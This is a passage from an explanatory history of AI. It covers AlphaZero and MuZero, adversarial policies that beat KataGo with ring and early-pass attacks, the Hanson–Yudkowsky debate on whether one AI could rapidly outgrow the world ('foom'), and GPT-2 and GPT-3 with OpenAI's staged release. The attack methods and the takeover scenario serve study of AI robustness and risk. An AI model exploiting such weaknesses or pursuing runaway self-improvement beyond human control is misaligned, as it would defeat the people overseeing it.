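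The Go network receives a position as 17 grids of numbers and chooses among 362 moves, while the shogi network receives 362 grids and chooses among 11,259. The shogi network therefore could not take in a Go position unless someone rebuilt its input, and the results gave no evidence that expertise in one game would help with another.

### How much the programmers built in

DeepMind described both programs as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), a psychologist at New York University, disagreed in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He treats cognition as a function of experience and of built-in algorithms, knowledge, and ways of representing a problem, so a real blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero had tree search and the rules of Go from the start. Its network was convolutional, so it applied the same pattern detectors all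 over the board and did not have to learn a shape separately for each corner. The programmers also built in the equivalence of rotated or reflected Go positions.

Silver and colleagues themselves list the rules, the board's grid structure and its symmetries as knowledge that someone would have to replace for another game. They also write that the method applies most directly to games of perfect information, in which both players see everything. But that sentence is in the technical methods, and Marcus is right that the conclusions don't mention this limit.

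Some of the built-in knowledge mattered less than he suggested. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries, even in Go, and still beat AlphaGo Zero, although it trained on batches of positions twice as large.

Tree search is harder to dismiss, because much of AlphaGo Zero's strength depended on it and nobody had trained it. Without search, the AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days had an Elo rating of 3,055, a little below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With search, its rating was 5,185. Marcus contrasts these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from the screen and the score, with no rules and no search. He suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go, failed and did not report it, but his only evidence is that it would have been easy to try. The ratings support his broader point better than this suspicion does.

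He also points out that the finished programs were inflexible. Someone who knows Go can play on a smaller board or try to lose, but AlphaZero would probably need retraining for either. Marcus accepts that the method may well reach superhuman strength in other two-player games with no chance and no hidden information. He sees no reason to expect the same in poker, or in Diplomacy, where players have to form alliances, let alone outside games.

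Board games are easy for a program to practise, and they can also be simulated perfectly because the rules fully define the game. Researchers could build a simulated patient for a medical program to practise on, but if the simulation is inaccurate, the program may learn things that work only in the simulation. For many practical problems, inaccurate simulation is probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of a suitable network.

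### MuZero and games with unknown rules

DeepMind answered part of the criticism with MuZero, which kept AlphaZero's tree search but did not use the rules to look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a network that first turns its input, such as a picture of an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each move the search considers, the network predicts the next hidden state, then uses it to predict which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to go. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, because the network is trained only to make predictions accurate enough for planning.

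MuZero matched its predecessors' superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, and achieved the best results then known on a large set of Atari games. Marcus had expected that covering both board games and Atari would take more built-in machinery than covering either alone. MuZero covered both with less information about the rules, which is good evidence against that particular prediction.

MuZero still had tree search built in, and it still depended on practice that was easy to get, because it learned its model of each game by playing the real game. Each game again required its own training. DeepMind only later tried to train one network on many tasks, with a model called Gato.

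### The errors in KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program, released in 2019, that learned through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Many professionals use it to practise and analyse their games. Its network is competitive with top professionals even without search, and far stronger with it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo.

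Their method changes self-play by having the attacking program play a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed KataGo any position and see the output, but had no access to its weights. They started with weak early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker began to win.

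The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. This attack relied on a technicality of the scoring rules, and a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely.

The researchers then trained a second attacker against the corrected program. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, far more than are needed to beat the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take over an hour even on fast home computers, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often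 fell sharply only one move before the capture.

This attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it, so it is exploiting a specific error. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win.

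The same trick works against other programs. The attacker itself won only 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but people have used the trick to beat both. Wang and colleagues also cite separate work in which a similarly trained attacker won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero using 800 simulations per move. The weakness is therefore unlikely to be unique to KataGo.

### Attempts to repair it

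In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions in which the ring attack was under way to start 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair after it had run for longer, along with two other defences. A new ring attacker beat KataGo's May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 simulations per move. A different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, though at only 512 simulations per move.

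For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended KataGo, and it won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations. More search helped KataGo considerably against this attacker, but another attacker, from the last of the nine rounds, still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations.

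The third defence was a different type of network. Wang and colleagues had found the weakness only in convolutional programs, so the convolutional design might have caused it. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which does not rely on convolution, to play Go at a professional level, but ring attacks beat it too.

That leaves self-play as a likely cause, although the experiments do not prove it. In self-play, both sides use the same network and so share its misjudgements. If the network gives little value to surrounding a ring, such positions will be rare in the games, and training will have little chance to correct the error. The failed repairs suggest that missing examples are not the whole problem. KataGo learned to handle the rings it practised on but misjudged slightly different ones, whereas people can learn the general idea from a short explanation.

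### What "superhuman" means here

Researchers call a Go program superhuman based on its results against opponents who are trying to play good Go, and KataGo meets that standard. But Morris and colleagues define Superhuman as outperforming everyone, and someone who knows the ring attack can beat KataGo regularly. Whether KataGo meets their definition depends on which opponents count and whether those opponents have had a chance to study it.

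Elo ratings hide the problem because they give each player a single number, and the player with the higher number should win more often. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. No three ratings can fit those results, because KataGo's would have to be both higher and lower than the attacker's. A rating summarizes strength well among players with broadly similar styles, but it is little help in predicting results against an opponent who has searched for a weakness.

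Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so these experiments cannot show how common such errors are in other systems. They do show that a serious error can go undiscovered despite great average strength and years of expert use. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited KataGo this way in the three years after its release, even though people were studying its play closely. Such an error hardly matters in a practice partner, but an adversary has a reason to look for one in a program that trades shares or guards a computer network. The program's average performance is then a poor guide to the losses.

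## From 2016: what researchers inferred from the Go programs about faster and broader AI

The Go programs became evidence in an argument that had started years earlier. In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated in a long series of blog posts whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the abilities of the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". The alternative was that broad ability would need a great many specialised parts, built by companies across the economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011.

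Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected an economy with human-level machines to grow much faster than today's. Yudkowsky thought the growth could happen inside one project, while Hanson expected it to spread across many.

### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky compared AI that improves itself with earlier sources of improvement. Evolution produced better animals, but the animals rarely changed how evolution worked. People invented writing and science, but their brains stayed much the same as those of the first farmers. An AI that understood its own design could change the intelligence making the improvements, so each gain would help it find the next. He thought such an AI might pull far ahead of everyone within weeks or even hours.

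Yudkowsky pictured a small team of programmers combining published research with a few deep insights of its own to build an AI that could reprogram itself, "a brain in a box in a basement". According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate written about 15 years after it began, he estimated that about ten insights were missing, of which perhaps only one or two were important. He also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind roughly as smart as a person's.

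Hanson asked why this was any more plausible than the same plan with ordinary tools. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never seemed to make the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

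He also listed conditions that help one competitor get far ahead of the others, such as a product whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information and shared standards have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added another factor, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

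The debaters used "architecture" for the basic design of a mind and "content" for what it has learned. Yudkowsky thought a better architecture had given humans their advantage over chimpanzees. Hanson saw that as a one-time gain that mattered because it let people accumulate culture. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of people with somewhat better brains who lived isolated in a forest.

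### The first exchange over AlphaGo

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui in January 2016, Yudkowsky called it a sign that human-level AI might be near, which he did not think Deep Blue or self-driving cars had been. In March, as AlphaGo won its third game against Lee Sedol, he argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016) that everything about the program fitted his side of the debate.

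In Yudkowsky's view, one company had a big insight and jumped far ahead. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the firms that sold Go programs, and had taken little from the best programs except tree search. AlphaGo's core resembled DeepMind's earlier Atari system, a single program that could learn dozens of different games without an expert on each. In 2008 Yudkowsky had noted that AI companies did not trade parts of their systems. Hanson had replied that they didn't because the systems were terrible, and that they would trade more as the systems improved. By 2016 the systems were much better, but Yudkowsky saw no more trading than before.

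Yudkowsky also stressed that only five months separated the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had gone from its first human landing to overpopulation in five months. He expected that a company might one day get an exciting result from a more general algorithm, put research and computing power into it, and get something far more powerful just as quickly.

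Yudkowsky had laughed at the idea that human professionals could spot AlphaGo's mistakes. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note that the loss partly invalidated his post. He called the program "superhuman with bugs" and wrote that people might be able to exploit such programs for longer than he had thought. The ring attack on KataGo suggests this correction was right.

Hanson replied by comparing firms with nations. A small, secretive team can greatly improve one product with a single innovation, as DeepMind had done. One innovation makes much less difference to a nation, which draws on many teams, and a nation that stopped sharing ideas with others would fall behind. Broad software, such as an operating system, likewise comes from larger teams and depends less on any one advance. Hanson argued that AGI would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a product's. AlphaGo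 had the range of an ordinary product, so he did not think it was clearly unusual for software.

Hanson gave foom some chance of happening. He asked for a dataset of software projects that would show whether some kinds of AI advance in larger and more widely useful jumps than other software. The request was fair because Yudkowsky's two striking cases, Atari and Go, came from the same company, and two successes are not enough to tell how often such jumps happen.

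### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case. In October 2017, he argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) that the program favored his position over Hanson's.

His first point was that AlphaGo Zero used none of the openings and tactics that people had worked out over centuries and taught to children, yet it became stronger than the versions that had learned from human games. Human knowledge had turned out to be unnecessary in Go, whereas Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him, thought that accumulated human knowledge would stop an AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once.

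The program was also simpler than its predecessor, with a single network and no hand-designed features. This suggests that strength did not come mostly from combining specialised parts, since the strongest program should then have been the most complicated.

The third point was that a single laboratory had done it. Yudkowsky thought that if other groups could not build their own AlphaGo Zero, they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise, or both. This point has held up less well, because DeepMind published the method and free programs such as Leela Zero and KataGo soon followed. Yudkowsky had noted in 2016 that DeepMind could publish AlphaGo's design because the world was not at stake, and a company might keep a more valuable method secret. But a lead that depends on secrecy is less secure than one that depends on an AI improving faster than its rivals.

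Finally, the program reached superhuman strength in only three days. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that matches against humans hardly mattered. No AI had redesigned itself along the way, so Yudkowsky concluded that something resembling foom could happen even without the self-improvement that most of his 2008 argument was about.

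Whether three days is fast depends on the comparison. An anonymous commenter under the post estimated that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime and that humanity has played about 5 trillion. AlphaGo Zero needed about 5 million, which is a millionth of humanity's total but more than 100 times a serious player's. The commenter thought a program that needed only 44,000 games would be a real reason to worry. Others replied that the number of games is a poor measure of people's experience, because people also learn by solving Go problems and discussing games.

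Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that people have some ability that makes them far more general. But AlphaGo lacked this ability, and its progress had still been fast and self-contained. He did not see why that would happen if progress was going to be slow, confined to one field at a time and dependent on a large market even for AI that had the ability.

One objection is that a problem can be easy because it is narrow, and that Go is especially easy to practise. Yudkowsky anticipated this and replied that Go had still taken people centuries to learn. If Hanson's side now believed that even a very fast AI could not quickly learn some essential facts about the real world, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

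Another commenter pointed out that a Go player can see everything that matters on the board, while someone who has never been to China can learn facts about it only by hearing or reading what other people know. A general AI, in the commenter's view, would also have to learn most things from people. The commenter predicted fairly well where language models would get their knowledge.

The argument from human evolution also looked weaker to some readers. Peter McCluskey, commenting on the same post, had moved toward Hanson's view after reading Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. In his summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests, and do better only at learning from others. He asked why, if humans have much better general intelligence, it is so hard to see at that age. Human brains mature slowly, which may be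 part of the answer, but the finding fits Hanson's idea that culture accounts for most of humans' advantage over other apes.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered within days that the question was how fast one system could improve, compared with the rest of the world, across tasks about as varied as those in the world economy. He thought a program that could only play Go was little evidence about that. Progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries. That estimate now looks much too long, but his main argument does not depend on it.

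He wrote that computer scientists had for decades been finding simple tools with superhuman performance. A computer sorts a list far better than a person can, and linear regression, a basic method for fitting a line to data, makes superhuman predictions with simple algebra. AlphaGo Zero was a new tool of this kind, or contained one, and he expected researchers to find more. But programmers solve most real problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. This is what he had meant by saying that architecture was not the key to AGI.

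For foom to happen, one team would have to find a last simple tool so powerful that, together with the existing ones, it could do nearly every job in the economy. Hanson did not believe any tool would be enough, though he admitted neither view was easy to disprove. The discovery of one more simple tool was just what he would have expected.

He proposed examining instead the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain was arguably one such system. Until someone built an artificial one, researchers could study the strongest and broadest software available, even if it was far below human level. One reader who leaned toward Hanson's view said that he would shift strongly toward Yudkowsky's if AI systems became steadily more capable for a long time without becoming more complex.

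Some readers thought Hanson was giving AlphaGo Zero too little weight. It had done better than earlier game programs by removing their complicated combinations of hand-built parts, which fit poorly with his claim that hard problems need complicated solutions. Similar neural networks had also done well at recognising images and playing Atari games. These readers saw the program as part of a pattern in which one kind of tool kept replacing specialised ones.

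### How much should AlphaGo Zero change someone's mind?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed about nearly everything AlphaGo Zero had done. They disagreed about how surprising those results would be if Hanson's view were right, and the likelihood ratio depends on that.

Suppose someone in 2017 gives the two views even odds. The percentages below are invented, but they show how much depends on that one judgement:

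| Chance of the result if Yudkowsky is right | Chance if Hanson is right | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterward, Yudkowsky to Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 75 to 25 |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60 to 40 |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 50 to 50 |

The result is substantial evidence for Yudkowsky's view if it was three times as likely on that view as on Hanson's. But if Hanson is right that people holding either view should have expected a tool like this eventually, the result doesn't change the odds between them.

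The 60% is probably too generous to Yudkowsky. He wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that reality was more extreme than even his own view. He may be right, and the ratio would still be 3 if the chances were 6% and 2%. But neither man published such numbers beforehand, so anyone who fills in the table now already knows the result and is guessing what each view would have implied.

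Hanson also compared AI breakthroughs to terrorist attacks. A big attack is some evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but each day without one is weak evidence that they are not. Even if the rate never changes, a big attack will happen occasionally. Likewise, people who revise their views after a breakthrough should also revise them slightly in the other direction during the months without one.

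A ratio only a little above 1 seems reasonable for foom itself. AlphaGo Zero was good evidence that a simple program can succeed without human expertise when it can generate its own practice, which should have surprised anyone who firmly believed in the importance of accumulated knowledge. It was much weaker evidence that a single system could overtake an entire economy, because a program can't generate its own practice for most of the economy's work.

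### GPT-3 and Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Language models were later a better test, because they covered many kinds of work. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, reread Yudkowsky's post and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard network with a lot of computing power could beat many specialised algorithms without further training for each task, and OpenAI had then improved it substantially just by making it bigger.

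He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead of the others, because GPT-3 did not beat the best specialised systems on many tasks. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been about a year or two ahead of its rivals. A lead like that is valuable to a company, but competitors had plenty of time to catch up, which they would not have in a foom.

In a 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagreed about what the Go programs and the rest of the deep learning boom had shown. Yudkowsky said he had "shifted a lot" over AlphaZero and deep learning. He said he had concentrated on self-improvement in 2008 because it was the most interesting way for AI to advance and his strongest answer to Hanson. He had missed the more boring possibility that researchers could make progress by running 10,000 of Google's chips on a problem.

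Yudkowsky still thought his argument about self-improvement was correct for AI that was already smart enough, but that other things had happened first. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make self-improvement less important, and that the argument was wrong with this assumption included. Yudkowsky accepted the point about the assumption but still believed that a sufficiently smart AI would foom if people lost control of it.

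His explanation also makes the "brain in a basement" scenario less plausible. If progress depends on thousands of specialised chips, AI may still improve faster than Hanson expected, but a small team will find it harder to build it alone and unnoticed.

### Whose predictions did better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* goes through the debate looking for predictions that events had already tested. It asks which of the two men's readers would have been more surprised by what happened:

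| Question | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Would Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, lead to strong AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, by a small margin |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would improvements in one AI project help others? | Hanson, who said yes |
| Would better algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
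| Would AI need knowledge that people had accumulated? | Unclear |
| Would simple designs work across many fields? | Unclear |

The review gives Hanson a slight lead overall but allows that a different weighting could produce a tie or a clear win for him. It attributes his successes to ordinary economics. He expected AI developers to settle on similar designs, as makers of most new technologies eventually do, and most adopted the same type of neural network, the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can now help with speech and images as well as text.

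The result on computing power is the most convincing. According to a comment under the review, the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold between 2012 and 2020. Over the same period, better algorithms cut the computing needed for one standard image-recognition task by a factor of about 44. Another commenter objected that even this figure came from a narrow test and did not show a general improvement in algorithms. The growth in computing power would have badly surprised someone who had learned from Yudkowsky that a 2008 desktop might be enough for a human-level mind.

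Hanson's win on sharing is more doubtful. Several commenters would have given that point to Yudkowsky, because developers usually train a new language model from scratch instead of transferring what an older one has learned. Others pointed out that researchers can connect a language model to an image model, or average the weights of two models that share their early training. Both sides have good examples, and the original predictions were too vague to settle who was right.

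Yudkowsky has claimed that he did better than Hanson on the question of breadth. He said in 2021 that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson had expected separate training for many specific fields. The reviewer searched the debate but did not find a clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would work across many fields. The nearest was his claim that an AI able to do biology research as well as a person would also be able to learn many other jobs. That is a prediction about breadth, but not about how complicated the system would be.

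Even so, this verdict on breadth seems too cautious. Hanson had praised Cyc and expected serious AI projects to import its hand-written knowledge. A reader who believed him would have been more surprised by GPT-3 than a reader who believed Yudkowsky, even if neither had expected anything quite like it.

### Hanson's test applied to language models

Language models are the kind of system Hanson wanted to examine, since they are both strong and broad. Their network design supports Yudkowsky's view. GPT-3 is mostly one large transformer, and the 2023 review describes it as simpler than AlphaGo. Developers did not have to design separate parts for subjects such as law and chemistry.

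The training data for general-purpose models supports Hanson's view. AlphaGo Zero generated its own data from the rules of Go, but GPT-4 was trained on a significant fraction of everything people have written. Developers also have to decide how much of the data should be code and how much should be in other languages. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that the paper on Google's PaLM 2 credits more people for the data than for the architecture. Even among games, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, in which players cannot see the whole map, began by learning from human play.

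OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes, which is how Hanson expected technology to advance. Critics of the review replied that the first system to reach a new level is often messy, and that developers later find a simpler way to get there. Hanson's test did not specify whether to count the code, the data or the years of engineering, so a language model can look complicated or simple depending on the choice.

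By 2026, companies' products also combined a language model with software that searched the web, ran programs, retrieved documents and kept notes on long tasks. Many firms had built those tools over decades, so these products did rely on parts from across the economy. But the same trained model operated most of the tools, for many kinds of work. Hanson was right that broad ability would draw heavily on what other people had already made, but he seems to have been wrong about how much separate engineering each field would need before one system could use it.

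## 2019 to 2022: GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gato, one trained system for many tasks

AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced in February 2019, was a single network that could attempt translation, summaries and trivia questions, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of web pages. It did most of these tasks badly, but GPT-3 did many of them much better the following year, with nearly the same design and more than 100 times as many weights.

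### How predicting the next word teaches other tasks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, write the probability of a whole text x, made up of tokens s₁ to sₙ, as a product:

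p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the weights to make real text more probable, usually by minimising a loss:

loss = −Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

The actual next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the model gave it 0.05. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the right answer.

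Some words are hard to predict without a particular skill. One page in GPT-2's training data contained the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", followed by "translated to English" and the translation. A model that has learned which English words correspond to the French ones can predict the translation more easily. Being able to add also helps a model predict the total on a bill, and being able to program helps it predict the line of code that follows a comment describing that line.

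The loss measures these skills only indirectly. A model can also reduce it by memorising common phrases, and failing to predict a digit in a sum raises it no more than failing to predict an equally improbable adjective. Translation and arithmetic therefore share the network's limited capacity with everything else that helps predict text, which is one reason early models were poor at them.

Radford and colleagues describe a narrow system as estimating p(output | input) and a general one as estimating p(output | input, task). With a language model, the user can write the task in the same text as the input. Translation and arithmetic problems both enter the model as tokens, and their answers come out as tokens, so the model doesn't need a separate input format for each task, whereas AlphaZero needed one for each game. The drawback is that a language model trained this way learns from text people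 wrote rather than from self-play, and the loss doesn't measure whether that text is true.

### A few-shot prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labeled examples and so producing a new set of weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. They put an instruction, some examples or both into the text and let the model continue it. "Zero-shot" means an instruction and no examples, and "few-shot" usually meant 10 to 100 examples. A shorter prompt shows how it works:

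```
Translate English to French.
bread = pain
apple = pomme
cheese =
```

Suppose the model had seen only "cheese =". The text might continue with a price or a definition, so the model might give "fromage" a probability of 1%. The instruction and the two examples make a French word far more likely, and might raise the probability of "fromage" to 90%. (Both percentages are invented.) The program then adds "fromage" to the text. For a longer answer, it would repeat the process one token at a time.

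If the next user types a few completed sums and then "35 + 19 =", the same network continues with a number, with no change to its weights.

Brown and colleagues could not tell how much GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt and how much it was recognising tasks from its training, and the answer probably varies by task. They asked it to recover words with a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, a puzzle that rarely appears on web pages. It succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100, so it seems to have learned something from the prompt. But if a prompt gives two French words and asks for the French word for "cheese", the model must already have learned the answer in training.

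### Where one model matched specialised systems

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and learned from about 8 million web pages. Without further training, it beat the previous best results on seven of eight text-prediction tests. It did poorly on most other tasks. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look up documents answered 30% to 50%. Radford and colleagues wrote that its performance without task-specific training was still far from usable in practice.

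GPT-2 translated French into English poorly, but the result still surprised the OpenAI researchers who trained it. They had deliberately removed pages that weren't in English from the training data, which left only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly 500 times less than researchers normally used. Even so, GPT-2 did better than several systems designed to learn translation without paired sentences.

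GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. The table gives its few-shot scores on a 0 to 100 scale, with GPT-2's where available:

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | – | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| French to English translation | 11.5 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to Romanian translation | – | 21.0 | 38.5 |
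| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 55 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Reading that requires arithmetic (DROP) | – | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Eight language tasks combined (SuperGLUE) | – | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | – | 49.4 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 beat the best trivia system even though that system could search a large collection of documents. It also beat the earlier French translation systems that Brown and colleagues had found, but they doubted this was a true record because they thought those systems were probably not the strongest. On a test of word meaning, GPT-3 did no better than chance, however they phrased the question. They also noticed that it struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

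So GPT-3 could do many more kinds of task than its specialised competitors, but it usually did not match them on their own tasks. For someone estimating the pace of AI progress in 2020, the difference between the GPT-2 and GPT-3 columns was more informative than the comparison with specialists. Translation and reading both improved a great deal when OpenAI built a larger model and trained it on more text, without designing a system for either task. The translation gain was not due to scale alone, though, because OpenAI had also stopped filtering out foreign languages, and 7% of GPT-3's training text was not in English.

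Some of GPT-3's scores might have come from memorised answers, because a bug had left some test questions in the training data and retraining was too expensive. Brown and colleagues compared scores with and without the suspect questions and found little difference on most tests. GPT-3 also got 80% of 2,000 three-digit additions right, though a search of the training data found only 17 of them. Its mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which also suggests that it was calculating.

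Predicting the next token led to programming ability only after a model had been trained on enough programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested models on 164 short programming problems. GPT-3 solved none of them, while Codex, a smaller GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, solved 29% on its first attempt.

### The staged release of GPT-2

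OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) that it would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2, because people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It listed fake news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) as possible misuses. It added that there might be other malicious uses it could not yet foresee.

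OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other laboratories could reproduce the model, and wanted to give researchers and governments time to discuss the consequences before that happened. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing successively larger versions and watching what happened after each.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
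|---|---|
| February | 8% of full size |
| May | About a quarter |
| August | About half |
| November | The full model |

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University argued that the model was ordinary progress on a problem many groups were working on, and that OpenAI was presuming its own work was special. Hugh Zhang compared GPT-2 to Photoshop in an open letter in *The Gradient*. He argued that people have learned to doubt pictures because everyone knows about Photoshop and can use it, and that secrecy would leave the public less prepared for fake text.

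The delay also kept the model less secret than the announcement suggested. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model. By November, others had published even larger language models, as OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. OpenAI finished the staged release anyway, to give later developers a complete example to learn from. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and its partnerships with outside researchers worth repeating.

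The widespread misuse that OpenAI feared did not occur in the next year. Brown and colleagues monitored forums where people discussed disinformation and computer fraud. They found much discussion of misuse just after GPT-2's announcement, but little experimentation later and no successful misuse. This is weak evidence for either side. OpenAI may have been too worried, or the model may have been too unreliable to be useful, since even a program that writes nonsense 1% of the time needs a person to check its output.

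OpenAI was treating a wide range of possible uses as a hazard in itself. DeepMind could list fairly completely what AlphaZero might do, but OpenAI could not do this for a model that would continue any text. Still, every harm OpenAI named came from convincing text, so fluency mattered at least as much as breadth. GROVER, a similar model specialised in writing news articles, supports this. It did far fewer things than GPT-2 but raised much the same worry about fake news. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it in 2019, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that they also held back the large versions at first.

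The worry about convincing text was reasonable. Brown and colleagues asked roughly 80 Americans to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3 from real ones, and the participants were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and had customers send requests to its servers, so it could cut off anyone who misused the model.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

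OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and most scores rose fairly smoothly with size, but arithmetic scores did not. The second-largest version, with 13 billion weights, got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right, and less than 10% of every other kind of arithmetic problem. The largest version got nearly all the two-digit problems right, and 80% of three-digit additions.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which larger models had an ability that smaller models lacked. They call such an ability emergent because nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This is worrying for safety because a company could test a model for a dangerous ability, find nothing, and then train a model ten times as large that unexpectedly has it.

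Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. More than 92% of the apparent jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, were found with one of two scoring methods that give no partial credit. The GPT-3 arithmetic test also gave no partial credit, so an answer with one wrong digit counted as wrong.

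Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. In this example, each model is ten times as large as the one before and p rises by a steady ten points:

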